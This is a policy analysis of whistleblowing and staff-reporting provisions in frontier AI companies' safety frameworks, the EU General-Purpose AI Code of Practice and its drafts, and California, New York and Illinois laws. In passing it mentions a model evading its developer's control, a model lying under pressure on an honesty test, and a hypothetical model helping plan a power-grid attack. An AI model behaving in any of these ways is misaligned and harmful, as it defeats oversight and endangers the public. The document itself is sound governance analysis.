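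The clause doesn't mention public disclosure, but Microsoft's general system may also partly make up for this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems, and cites annual statistics as one way companies do this. But companywide figures would reveal little about the framework unless Microsoft counted reports about it separately. The index does not grade Microsoft, so there are no survey answers from the company to compare with the clause.

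### xAI's clause from 2025 to 2026

xAI's early versions mentioned two routes, one inside the company and one to the government.

| Version | Reporting a breach inside the company | Reporting a danger to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of February 10 and 20, 2025 | xAI "will allow" anonymous reports of "noncompliance" | Staff have protections for raising "imminent threats to public safety" |
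| Risk Management Framework, August 20, 2025 | xAI "will allow" anonymous reports of "nonadherence" | Unchanged |
| Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, December 30, 2025 | xAI "allow[s]" such reports | Unchanged |
| Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 30, 2026 | No provision | No provision for staff |

In the first draft of its framework, xAI (2025) promised that employees could "anonymously report concerns about noncompliance, with protections from retaliation". The draft applied only to future models not yet in development, so employees had little to report at that point. A second draft ten days later repeated both the promise and the restriction. xAI had planned to publish an update within three months, but took six.

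The internal clause was easy to miss because xAI put it in a list of the types of information it "may publish", under an item on reviewing its own adherence. METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks and a Future of Life Institute comparison from the same period both quote the sentence about government agencies but omit the internal clause.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August version, also weakened a promise next to the government route. In February, xAI wrote that on learning of an imminent threat it "would immediately notify" law enforcement. From August it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted. The employee's own route to the authorities therefore became more important, since the company no longer promised to contact them itself.

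In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) changed "we will allow" to "we allow". By then xAI was presenting the document as the way it complied with California's SB 53. Six months later the company rewrote the framework along the lines of the EU Code of Practice, whose safety chapter it has signed, and xAI (2026) left out both reporting routes. The new version has no change log, so a reader would have to compare the versions to notice the omission.

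Two passages in the June version of xAI's framework come close to a reporting route. In the first, xAI lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may identify critical incidents or imminent threats. OpenAI's legal framework contains the same phrase, but OpenAI also has a reporting clause elsewhere. In the second, xAI says it may use "(anonymous) reporting channels" to monitor a model after release. That passage is about gathering information on the model and does not offer staff a way to report the company. xAI also promises continuing legal and compliance reviews of its adherence to the framework, but does not explain how an employee could prompt one.

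### Reporting a danger and reporting a breach

xAI's two routes served different purposes. An employee who reports a danger tells the authorities that people may soon come to harm, whether or not the company broke a rule. An employee who reports a breach tells the company that it broke its own rule, whether or not anyone is in danger.

xAI's December framework contains a good example. It set a limit for releasing a model, which had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Suppose an engineer found, just before a launch, that the model answered 1 in 10. That would look like a breach, and the evidence would be a test result and a published number. But the engineer could hardly call it an imminent threat without knowing whether anyone dangerous was about to use the model.

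If the model had passed every test and the engineer saw it helping a user plan an attack on a power grid that night, a clause on nonadherence would not apply because no one had broken the framework. The authorities would still need to know at once.

Breaches often come to light before dangers do, because companies set safety limits with a margin. If staff can report only dangers, the company may learn of a problem too late to fix it quietly. Employees who can report breaches only internally have to trust the company to handle its own emergencies. The early versions of xAI's framework covered both cases, at least on paper, while Microsoft's clause covers only internal reports.

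xAI itself had promised to protect internal reports, and it withdrew that promise by deleting the clause. The sentence about government agencies described protections that employees "have", presumably under the law, so deleting it doesn't remove them. Staff may be less likely to know about them, though. SB 53 protects both internal reports and reports to government agencies.

In September 2025, The Information reported that xAI had broken its safety policy with a coding model. An employee who knew about this could have used the internal reporting route in the August framework, but would have struggled to describe the breach as an imminent threat to public safety.

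Breaches are harder to identify under the June 2026 version because xAI removed the 1-in-20 limit. It also removed a requirement that a model's rate of lying stay below 50% on a test of honesty under pressure. Even before that, xAI had written that the benefits of a release could outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark, so exceeding a limit was not always a clear breach. xAI still has some firm duties, such as fully assessing its frontier models at least once a year.

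### xAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute

xAI answered the institute's survey twice in 2025. Both times it reported having a whistleblowing policy that it does not publish, but the two descriptions of the policy differ.

| Question | July 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Is reporting anonymous? | No | Yes, with no technical measures specified |
| Who can start an investigation? | Management must approve it | The whistleblowing function, independently |
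| Does the policy cover breaches of the safety framework? | Not selected | Not selected |
| What else does it cover? | Violations of law, other safety concerns, pressure to lower standards, misleading statements | Violations of law |
| When does it protect reports outside the company? | Imminent risk of serious harm, or reasonable fear of physical harm | Any report to a competent regulator |

xAI's February draft promised anonymous reporting, but this was still only a plan in July, according to the company's answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey. By late 2025 the policy allowed anonymous reports, according to xAI's answers to the institute's second survey, and the December framework described anonymous reporting in the present tense. Both versions of the framework may therefore have been accurate when they were written.

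xAI's framework and its survey answers conflict on what staff can report. Throughout 2025, the framework publicly offered staff a way to report breaches of it, but xAI never ticked the survey's box for such breaches when describing its policy. The framework's clause may have been the only text that mentioned them. Under SB 53, such a breach can now count as a violation of law, but an employee reading a policy about "violations of applicable laws" might not realize that.

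xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. The institute reused its late 2025 answers and gave its policy an average of 1.0 out of 10, compared with 4.7 for Meta and 5.7 for Anthropic. It gave xAI zero for protecting people who report breaches of safety frameworks. That was too harsh at the time, because the institute collected evidence until June 3 and the December framework, then in force, promised exactly this protection. Since June 30, when xAI removed the promise, a zero has been easier to defend.

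The clause's protection was narrow in any case, because it covered employees who reported anonymously, who are the hardest to punish, and was unclear about those who gave their names. In a lawsuit described in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), the engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leaders about safety. He says he had complained repeatedly to his supervisors that the company was not prioritizing safety in developing its chatbot, Grok. As far as is publicly known, the court has yet to test these allegations. Even if they are true, the August clause might not have covered him, because he complained openly and his concern may not have been about a breach of the framework.

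### Both companies on the nine features

The table uses xAI's December 2025 text, the last with a clause, alongside the version that replaced it.

| Feature | Microsoft, February 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | All employees | Employees | Employees, for incidents |
| What they may report | Concerns about the framework, its implementation and wider AI governance | Nonadherence; imminent threats, to the government | Critical incidents and imminent threats |
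| Recipient | Existing internal channels | None named inside the company | None named |
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | No promise to staff |
| Bypass route | None | None | None |
| Duty to investigate | Serious incidents only | None for staff reports | Critical incidents and imminent threats |
| Reporting to the board | General oversight only | None | None |
| Disclosure to the public | None | None promised | None |
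| Protection from retaliation | Yes | Yes, for anonymous reports | None |

Some of the gaps in Microsoft's framework are less serious than they look. Staff can send reports through the Integrity Portal, and companywide statistics may provide some disclosure. Rules on investigations, conflicts of interest and reports to directors would normally be in general documents such as the Trust Code, which staff can consult. General documents are least likely to cover technical review, and neither version of the framework commits Microsoft to having reports about model testing examined by someone who understands it.

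xAI has no published policy to fill the gaps. On its *Trust & Safety* page, it invites anyone who encounters a safety problem with its models or products to get in touch, which suits users better than employees with a complaint about their managers. The survey answers give some details, such as that staff could report to a manager, human resources or the legal department. But they describe a private policy as it stood in late 2025, and xAI can change it without telling anyone outside the company.

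## The EU Code of Practice and its drafts

xAI deleted its reporting clause in June 2026 while rewriting its framework to follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code did not prevent this because its final text mentions internal reporting channels and protection from retaliation only as examples of good practice. Earlier drafts would have made some of this a firm commitment.

### What the Code is

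The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on those whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The extra duties, set out in Article 55, are to test these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure (CSET, 2025). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

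The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, and the Code is meant to provide it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the Code as a voluntary tool, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have since confirmed that it is adequate. A company that signs the Code can show that it meets its duties by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it showed this another way.

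CSET describes this benefit as a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. Under the Code's objectives, however, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Zacherl (2025), one of the drafters, reproduces these objectives in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial edition.

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Each company that signs the chapter must adopt a "Safety and Security Framework", the same kind of document as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The required contents include risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and a description of who is responsible for what, but not a procedure for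 staff reports. OpenAI could therefore leave a reporting clause out of its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to meet the Code.

### Measure 8.3, item by item

The provision on staff is in Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), under the commitment on allocating responsibility. Its one firm commitment is that signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The measure then lists seven "examples of indicators" of such a culture, joined by "and/or".

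| Example in Measure 8.3 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly communicating the framework to staff | Where to report a breach of it |
| Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk | Who must answer the challenge |
| Incentives and independence discourage staff who assess risk from taking too much of it | Staff in other roles |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Whether anyone outside sees the results |
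| Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | The recipient, anonymity and any deadline |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it readily available | Whether the public can read it |
| The company does not retaliate against people who give information to the authorities | Reports made inside the company |

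The example on reporting channels sets a higher standard than most company clauses in also considering whether people use the channel, not only whether one exists. A channel unused for two years would be a poor sign, although a small company with few breaches might have few reports. Anthropic no longer promises to publish information on internal reports, so outsiders could not apply this test to it, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, could ask for the information.

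The example on the whistleblower policy covers both telling workers about the policy and letting them read it, for example by publishing it on the company's website. An internal page that every worker can open would presumably be enough, so xAI could keep its policy private and still cite this example. Contractors might be worse off with an internal page, since they may not have access to it.

### Which parts are firm

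Elsewhere in the chapter, the drafters used "include" for lists they meant to bind. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a set that is "the minimum required", and under Measure 8.2 signatories' allocation of resources "will include" staff, money, information and computing power. For risk culture the drafters wrote "examples", so a company could do only some of the seven things, or promote a healthy culture in some other way, and argue that it had kept its commitment.

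It would still have to act, though, because the firm sentence requires "appropriate" measures. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for managing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Signatories must also track their processes and key decisions on risk so they can show the AI Office how they follow the chapter. A company without a reporting channel would struggle to explain how it learns of problems its managers miss.

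However, the glossary's definition of best practice has a weakness because it depends on what the companies themselves accept as best at a given time. If most of them publish their reporting policies, a company that does not will appear to fall short of best practice, but if several follow xAI and drop their clauses, the standard may weaken.

CSET's summary is a little firmer than Measure 8.3 itself. It says companies "are also expected" to foster a healthy risk culture, and its examples are regular information about the whistleblower policy, internal challenge and a commitment not to retaliate. Regulators may come to expect all three, but Measure 8.3 makes none of them compulsory.

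### What non-retaliation means in the Code

The last example, the most carefully worded, covers any person who shares information about systemic risks from the company's models, if they acquired it through work for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Someone who turns out to be wrong can therefore still qualify. "Any person" is broader than "employees" in xAI's old clause, and seems to include contractors and former staff.

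The definition of retaliation covers any direct or indirect harm, including dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. Unlike OpenAI's policy, it makes no exception for honest feedback.

It covers only information about systemic risks that goes "to competent authorities", which do not include outside evaluators such as METR. The wording clearly covers an engineer who tells the AI Office that a model gives usable help with a biological weapon, but it may not cover one who reports that the company missed an internal deadline for a risk assessment, unless the delay left a risk unexamined.

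The example protects a person "publishing or providing" information, and it is unclear whether the phrase "to competent authorities" applies to "publishing" as well as "providing". If it applies only to "providing", someone who gave the information to a newspaper would also be protected. Applying it to both is awkward in ordinary English, since people do not usually publish things to an authority, but it fits the purpose of the March 2025 draft, which covered only information given to authorities. A company accused of retaliation would probably argue that it applies to both.

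The example does not mention people who report inside the company, so their protection has to come from company policy or the law.

### From the first draft to the final text

| Version | Provision on staff reports | Status | Notice of a channel at the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 14, 2024 | Measure 19: whistleblowing channels and "appropriate" protections | Commitment | Tell employees about a mailbox, if it is operational |
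| Second draft, December 19, 2024 | Commitment 18: channels and protections as required by the EU Whistleblower Directive | Commitment for signatories with more than 50 employees, encouragement for smaller ones | The same |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Commitment II.13: no retaliation against workers who inform the authorities | Commitment for all | Tell workers at least once a year, if a mailbox exists |
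| Final text, July 10, 2025 | Part of Measure 8.3 | Examples | None |

The first draft, which the European Commission opened for comments until November 28, 2024, contained little on this subject. Apart from the general commitment, its only concrete step was to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints. The drafters also asked whether to highlight or clarify parts of the Whistleblower Directive, the EU's general law protecting people who report breaches, and whether to add measures of their own.

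The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists five of the Directive's main duties in its whistleblowing commitment and explains that various stakeholders had asked for this. It also suggests six performance indicators, which go well beyond most company clauses. For example, a company might show that it has an anonymous channel specifically for concerns about its most advanced models, records AI-related reports by type, and tracks how long it takes to respond. Under a separate commitment on documentation, the company would keep evidence of its whistleblower policy to show the AI Office on request.

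The second draft treated risk culture more gently. It only encouraged signatories to promote a healthy one, including by rewarding staff who flag risks.

In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced the whistleblowing commitment with a narrower one. Signatories would not retaliate against any worker who gave information about systemic risks to the AI Office or national authorities, and would remind workers of the AI Office mailbox once a year. The draft dropped the reporting channels, the anonymity and the record of reports, and removed performance indicators throughout the Code.

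The drafters gave two reasons. First, some stakeholders feared that a summary of the Directive might differ from the Directive and create legal uncertainty. Several small companies and civil society groups wanted to keep a reference to the Directive, so the drafters proposed moving the list of duties to a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a text but does not add commitments. Second, the Directive does not apply to companies with fewer than 50 employees. To cover these companies, the drafters derived a requirement not to retaliate, which they called "modest", from Article 55 of the AI Act.

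The first reason has some merit, because two versions of the same duty invite disputes over which one applies. But it does not explain why the Code could not cover things the Directive leaves out, such as a channel for concerns about advanced models. The summary of changes does not discuss the removal of this commitment's indicators.

At the same time, the third draft made promoting a healthy risk culture compulsory by using "shall". It listed five signs of such a culture, including staff being comfortable speaking up and actively using reporting channels. A company would also have met the measure by following certain international standards or the US government's framework for managing AI risk, but the final text does not include this option.

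In July, the drafters folded the separate commitment into the risk culture measure and added the examples on the whistleblower policy and retaliation. They strengthened the wording on retaliation by changing "any worker" to "any person" and adding a list of forbidden acts, but it now carries less force because a promise that every signatory would have made became one of seven examples. They also replaced the annual reminder about the AI Office mailbox with one about the company's own policy, so the final Code has no provision for companies to tell staff how to reach the regulator.

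Unlike the second and third drafts, the final chapter has no notes on changes, so it does not explain this step. In a statement published with it, the chairs and vice-chairs mentioned difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints" but did not connect them to staff reports. Article 55 is a plausible source of the difficulty. It requires companies to assess and mitigate risks but does not mention their employees, so it is a weak basis for a commitment on retaliation.

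Pressure from companies may also have played a part. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, as saying of the Code as a whole that model providers had "obtained important concessions".

The chairs and vice-chairs identified whistleblower protection as a gap in EU law that the Code could not fill. They recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for reports about AI, allow anonymous reports, and give people who use the channel the same rights they would have when reporting to a national authority.

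### The Whistleblower Directive and Article 87

For staff in the EU, the Whistleblower Directive (Directive 2019/1937) matters more than Measure 8.3. Member states must turn the Directive into national law, which employees can rely on whether or not their company has signed the Code. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. According to a recital in the final Code, Measure 8.3 does not affect these duties.

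The list in the second draft summarizes what the Directive requires. A company must set up secure and confidential channels that accept written and spoken reports, and appoint an impartial person or department to handle them. It must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It must also keep records, explain how to report inside and outside the company, and protect reporters from retaliation. Neither Anthropic's clause nor OpenAI's sets deadlines for acknowledgment or feedback. Requiring an impartial handler would rule out sending every complaint about a release to the executive who approved it.

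The Directive protects employees who report breaches of the AI Act, but a breach of a company's own framework is not automatically a breach of the Act. A company that released a model without testing it for systemic risks would breach both Article 55 and its framework, so an employee who reported this should be protected. A company that failed to send its board a quarterly update promised in its framework would probably not breach the Act. If it had signed the Code, it would be breaking its commitment to implement the framework, but the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act, and breaking it is not in itself an infringement.

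The AI Office opened a reporting channel, the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, before the Directive covered reports about the Act, which left a gap in protection until recently. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reported the Commission's explanation that protection from retaliation would not automatically apply to such reports until August 2, 2026, and that confidentiality would be the main safeguard until then. Some people already had protection under EU law on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. Karl Koch of AIWI made the same point about product safety rules in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

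The Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026. Companies' duties on general-purpose models began a year earlier, so an employee who reported a breach of those duties during that year could not be sure of protection.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models can use the tool, in any EU language, and attach documents. A secure inbox lets people follow their report's progress and answer questions without giving their names. This meets the chairs' request for a dedicated, anonymous channel. Feedback should come within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

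It is less clear how much the Directive helps staff outside the EU, and most of the companies are American. Koch compared the tool with US practice, where regulators accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office but would probably have to rely on American law, including California's SB 53, for protection against retaliation.

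### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 organizations that have signed the whole Code, though it notes that some signatories may not appear immediately. Four of the 21 are among the six developers whose frameworks are relevant here: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Many of these companies probably have no model with systemic risk, in which case Measure 8.3 places no requirements on them for now.

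xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It therefore accepted the part of the Code that deals with staff reports, and then removed its own reporting clause eleven months after the Code came out. The chapter also requires a changelog with every update of a framework, explaining how and why it changed. xAI's public version from June 2026 has none. The company may have given one to the AI Office, since the chapter requires it to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where publication is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

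Meta declined to sign the Code but still has to comply with the Act. CSET pointed out that the Code indicates how much detail regulators might expect from companies that choose their own methods. Meta's refusal has had no visible effect on its clause on reporting noncompliance, which promises anonymity although the Code does not specifically require it.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. It spent that year supporting companies, collecting information and holding "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information and documents, get access to models for testing, and require companies to correct problems or reduce risks.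 In serious cases it may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These powers do not yet apply to every model, because companies generally have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office still prefers to start with these dialogues and expects to use its formal powers where the dialogues do not settle its concerns.

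The AI Office enforces the Act, so to fine a company for ignoring Measure 8.3, it would have to prove a breach of the Act itself, which would be difficult from a missing reporting channel alone. The AI Office's power to demand information is more promising. It could ask a signatory how many reports its staff had made in the past year and what the company did about them, and it could fine a company that refused or answered inaccurately. National authorities and courts are mainly responsible for enforcing the Directive's rules on channels and retaliation.

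Staff reports could be valuable to an office of this size. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the enforcement powers took effect. A year earlier, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs had urged the Commission to expand the AI Safety unit to 100 people. An advisory panel of 60 independent experts also supports the work.

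The need for inside information became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Someone at the company could have told the AI Office sooner through its reporting tool, but until August that person might have had no protection under the Directive.

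## What California and other US states require

A company whose framework has no reporting clause may still have a legal duty to give staff a reporting channel. In California, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has imposed that duty since January 1, 2026. When xAI deleted the reporting clause from its framework in June 2026, the law still required it to give its safety staff a way to report anonymously.

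### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The ban on retaliation covers every frontier developer, but only large ones must publish a framework and run an anonymous reporting channel.

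The law gives special protections to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include deaths caused by loss of control of a model. An engineer who tests models for biological risks clearly qualifies, but one who maintains servers and happens to see that a test never ran may not. The definition does not mention contractors, so it probably leaves out those whose chats with Anthropic's models went unfiltered.

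Other employees can rely on an older part of the state's Labor Code, which SB 53 expressly preserves. According to METR, it protects all California-based employees who report a violation of any state or federal statute to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to correct the problem. It would therefore protect the server engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53. Reporting a danger that broke no law would be riskier, because SB 53 protects those reports only when covered employees make them.

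### Is a breach of the framework reportable?

A covered employee may report a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

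A large developer that breaches its own framework violates the Act, although the Act does not list such a breach as a separate ground for a report. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and it can be penalized for failing to comply. An employee who learns that a team skipped a test the developer promised in its framework can therefore report it without having to show that the model is dangerous.

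Whether an employee can report a breach of a company's safety framework under SB 53 depends on which document the company uses to comply with the law. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate framework for SB 53, which their published reporting clauses do not cover. If Anthropic missed a deadline that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, an employee could report it under Anthropic's reporting clause but might have no violation to report under SB 53. The employee could argue that the policy also counts as a framework under SB 53, which defines one as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. That argument is plausible, but relying on it would be risky.

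The Act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the prohibition also covers statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

If a company announces that a model passed every required test, but an engineer knows that one test never ran, the skipped test is a violation and the announcement may be another. The rule against false statements could cover some lapses under a voluntary framework too, because a false claim that a safeguard is working concerns the management of catastrophic risk, whichever document promised the safeguard. An internal report also weakens the company's defense, because managers who have read that the test never ran can hardly keep claiming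 in good faith that it did.

### The anonymous channel

Large developers must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report a danger or a violation anonymously. According to LawAI, other employees can most likely use the process too.

The company must update the person who made the report every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. If the report is anonymous, the company needs a system that carries messages both ways, like the platform Anthropic's staff had in 2024, rather than a drop box. The Act does not separately require an investigation, but a company will find it hard to give these updates without conducting one.

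The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This is more demanding than Anthropic's clause, which requires only a quarterly update and might allow the company to give just the number of reports. Directors who read the reports themselves can judge whether management's responses address them.

If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share it does not apply to that person. The other directors still receive the report, so SB 53 provides a partial bypass route even for complaints about a chief executive, which Anthropic's framework has never done. Read literally, the exception allows the company to withhold the report from the accused but does not require it to. The Act also does not specify who first opens a report. Meta's clause, which sends every report to two named executives even if it accuses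 them, may therefore be lawful, although it defeats the apparent purpose of the exception.

An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" the report shows a danger or a violation. The ban might not protect someone who reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion, so it is safer for them to report anonymously.

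Developers must inform covered employees of their rights through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law with recognizing that employees need both a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

### Remedies

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue under rules that favor the employee more than in an ordinary lawsuit. The employee must show that retaliation for a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against them, such as a dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The court may award attorney's fees. It can also order temporary relief while the case continues. When deciding on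 that relief, it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from asserting their rights. An appeal does not suspend the relief.

The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, supervisors, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so it wouldn't apply to a dispute like the one over Korbak's communications with METR unless the employee had also reported to someone on the list.

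Only the Attorney General can seek the Act's civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's framework. It does not cover failure to run the reporting channel, because that duty is in the Labor Code. But if a company includes a reporting clause in the framework it publishes for California, it probably must comply with that clause. xAI probably had to comply with its own clause for this reason from January to June 2026. A cautious company lawyer could see this as a reason to keep reporting clauses in the voluntary framework and leave them out of the one published for California.

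SB 53 will also make some information public. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The summaries will not include reports that stay inside a company.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, makes it a violation for a company to breach its own framework, but it does not protect employees who report a breach or require an internal reporting channel.

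The first draft of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), introduced that March, would have protected employees, contractors, unpaid advisors and corporate officers who told the developer or the Attorney General about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. A developer that retaliated could have owed each affected employee up to $10,000 per violation. The draft covered risk "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law", so it would have protected someone who reported a danger that broke no rule. It would not have protected someone who reported a skipped test unless skipping it also created such a risk, and it did not require an anonymous channel.

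Lawmakers removed the section before they passed the bill in June 2025, and the New York State Senate's text of the bill as passed does not include it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states, instead attributes the removal to the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports the explanation of the sponsor, Alex Bores, whose office believed that existing New York labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct. That may be right about retaliation, but it does not explain how an employee is supposed to report anonymously inside a company that has no channel for doing so.

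The final New York text (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's rule on false statements. The 2025 bill also prohibited misleading omissions in required documents, but only if the developer made them knowingly. The rule on statements now requires no proof that the developer knew a statement was false, but a company that leaves a lapse out of a document may be harder to pursue.

Illinois followed California much more closely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to provide the same anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly sharing, with the same exception for accused officers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of it. Both companies were therefore willing to accept a duty to give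 monthly updates, which neither has included in its own clause.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework duties a year later |
| Breach of the company's own framework | Violation, up to $1 million | Violation, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Violation, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
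| False statements about compliance | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Protection for people who report | Covered employees; general labor law for others | None in the Act | Covered employees; general whistleblower law for others |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required | Not required | Required |
| Updates | Monthly to the reporter, quarterly to officers and directors | None | Same as California |
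| Special rules for retaliation lawsuits | Fees, temporary relief and burden of proof | None | None |

The Illinois law omits California's provisions on fees, temporary relief and the burden of proof, and creates no private right to sue. But it is broader in other ways, such as letting covered employees also report to the state's emergency management agency. METR points out that SB 315 amended the Illinois Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith disclosure of any violation, without specifying who must receive it. That may protect an employee who goes to the press, which is not on California's list of recipients.

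Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require an annual independent audit of whether the company followed its framework. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls but has no explicit duty to check the reporting channel, which a different section of the law covers. In 2027, Illinois employees will have the channel but the state will not yet require a framework, so breaching a framework that year will probably not violate Illinois law.

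### Did the law prompt the 2026 revisions?

OpenAI's revised reporting policy took effect eleven days after SB 53 did, and Anthropic's new clause, which includes quarterly board updates, followed in late February. Neither company appears to have named the law as a reason, and Anthropic gave only general reasons for version 3.0. Under OpenAI's policy, staff can report to the California Attorney General, so its drafters clearly had state law in mind, but this does not explain why OpenAI revised the policy.

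The quarterly interval is weak evidence that Anthropic wrote its clause to match SB 53, because its first framework already required quarterly reports to the board on deficiencies in 2023, two years before the law. The requirement that the board hear about reports "whether substantiated or not" is stronger evidence. SB 53 also requires that directors see every report, while Anthropic's earlier clause let the RSO decide which cases were substantial. However, a clause written to match the law would probably have included monthly updates to the person who made the report, and Anthropic's does not.

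OpenAI's text fits the law no better, because it promises people who report safety concerns only a notice when the review ends. OpenAI might send monthly updates anyway. Its revision may have had other causes, including AIWI's 2025 campaign for better policies, though OpenAI told the group that the work began before AIWI's critique arrived.

The companies also influenced the legislature. California's lawmakers wrote in the bill's findings that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. Where a clause resembles the law, either could therefore have influenced the other. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the timing suggests that the law influenced their clauses, but the wording neither confirms this nor rules it out.

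The case is stronger for Meta, which in its April 2026 clause repeats SB 53's phrase "specific and substantial danger" and promises reporters updates on the status of their report and the steps taken, similar to those the law requires. Yet three months after SB 53 took effect, Meta described its protocol as still under development. If the law covered Meta by then, the company should already have had a working channel, and its general complaint policy may have served as one in the meantime.

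## The clauses side by side

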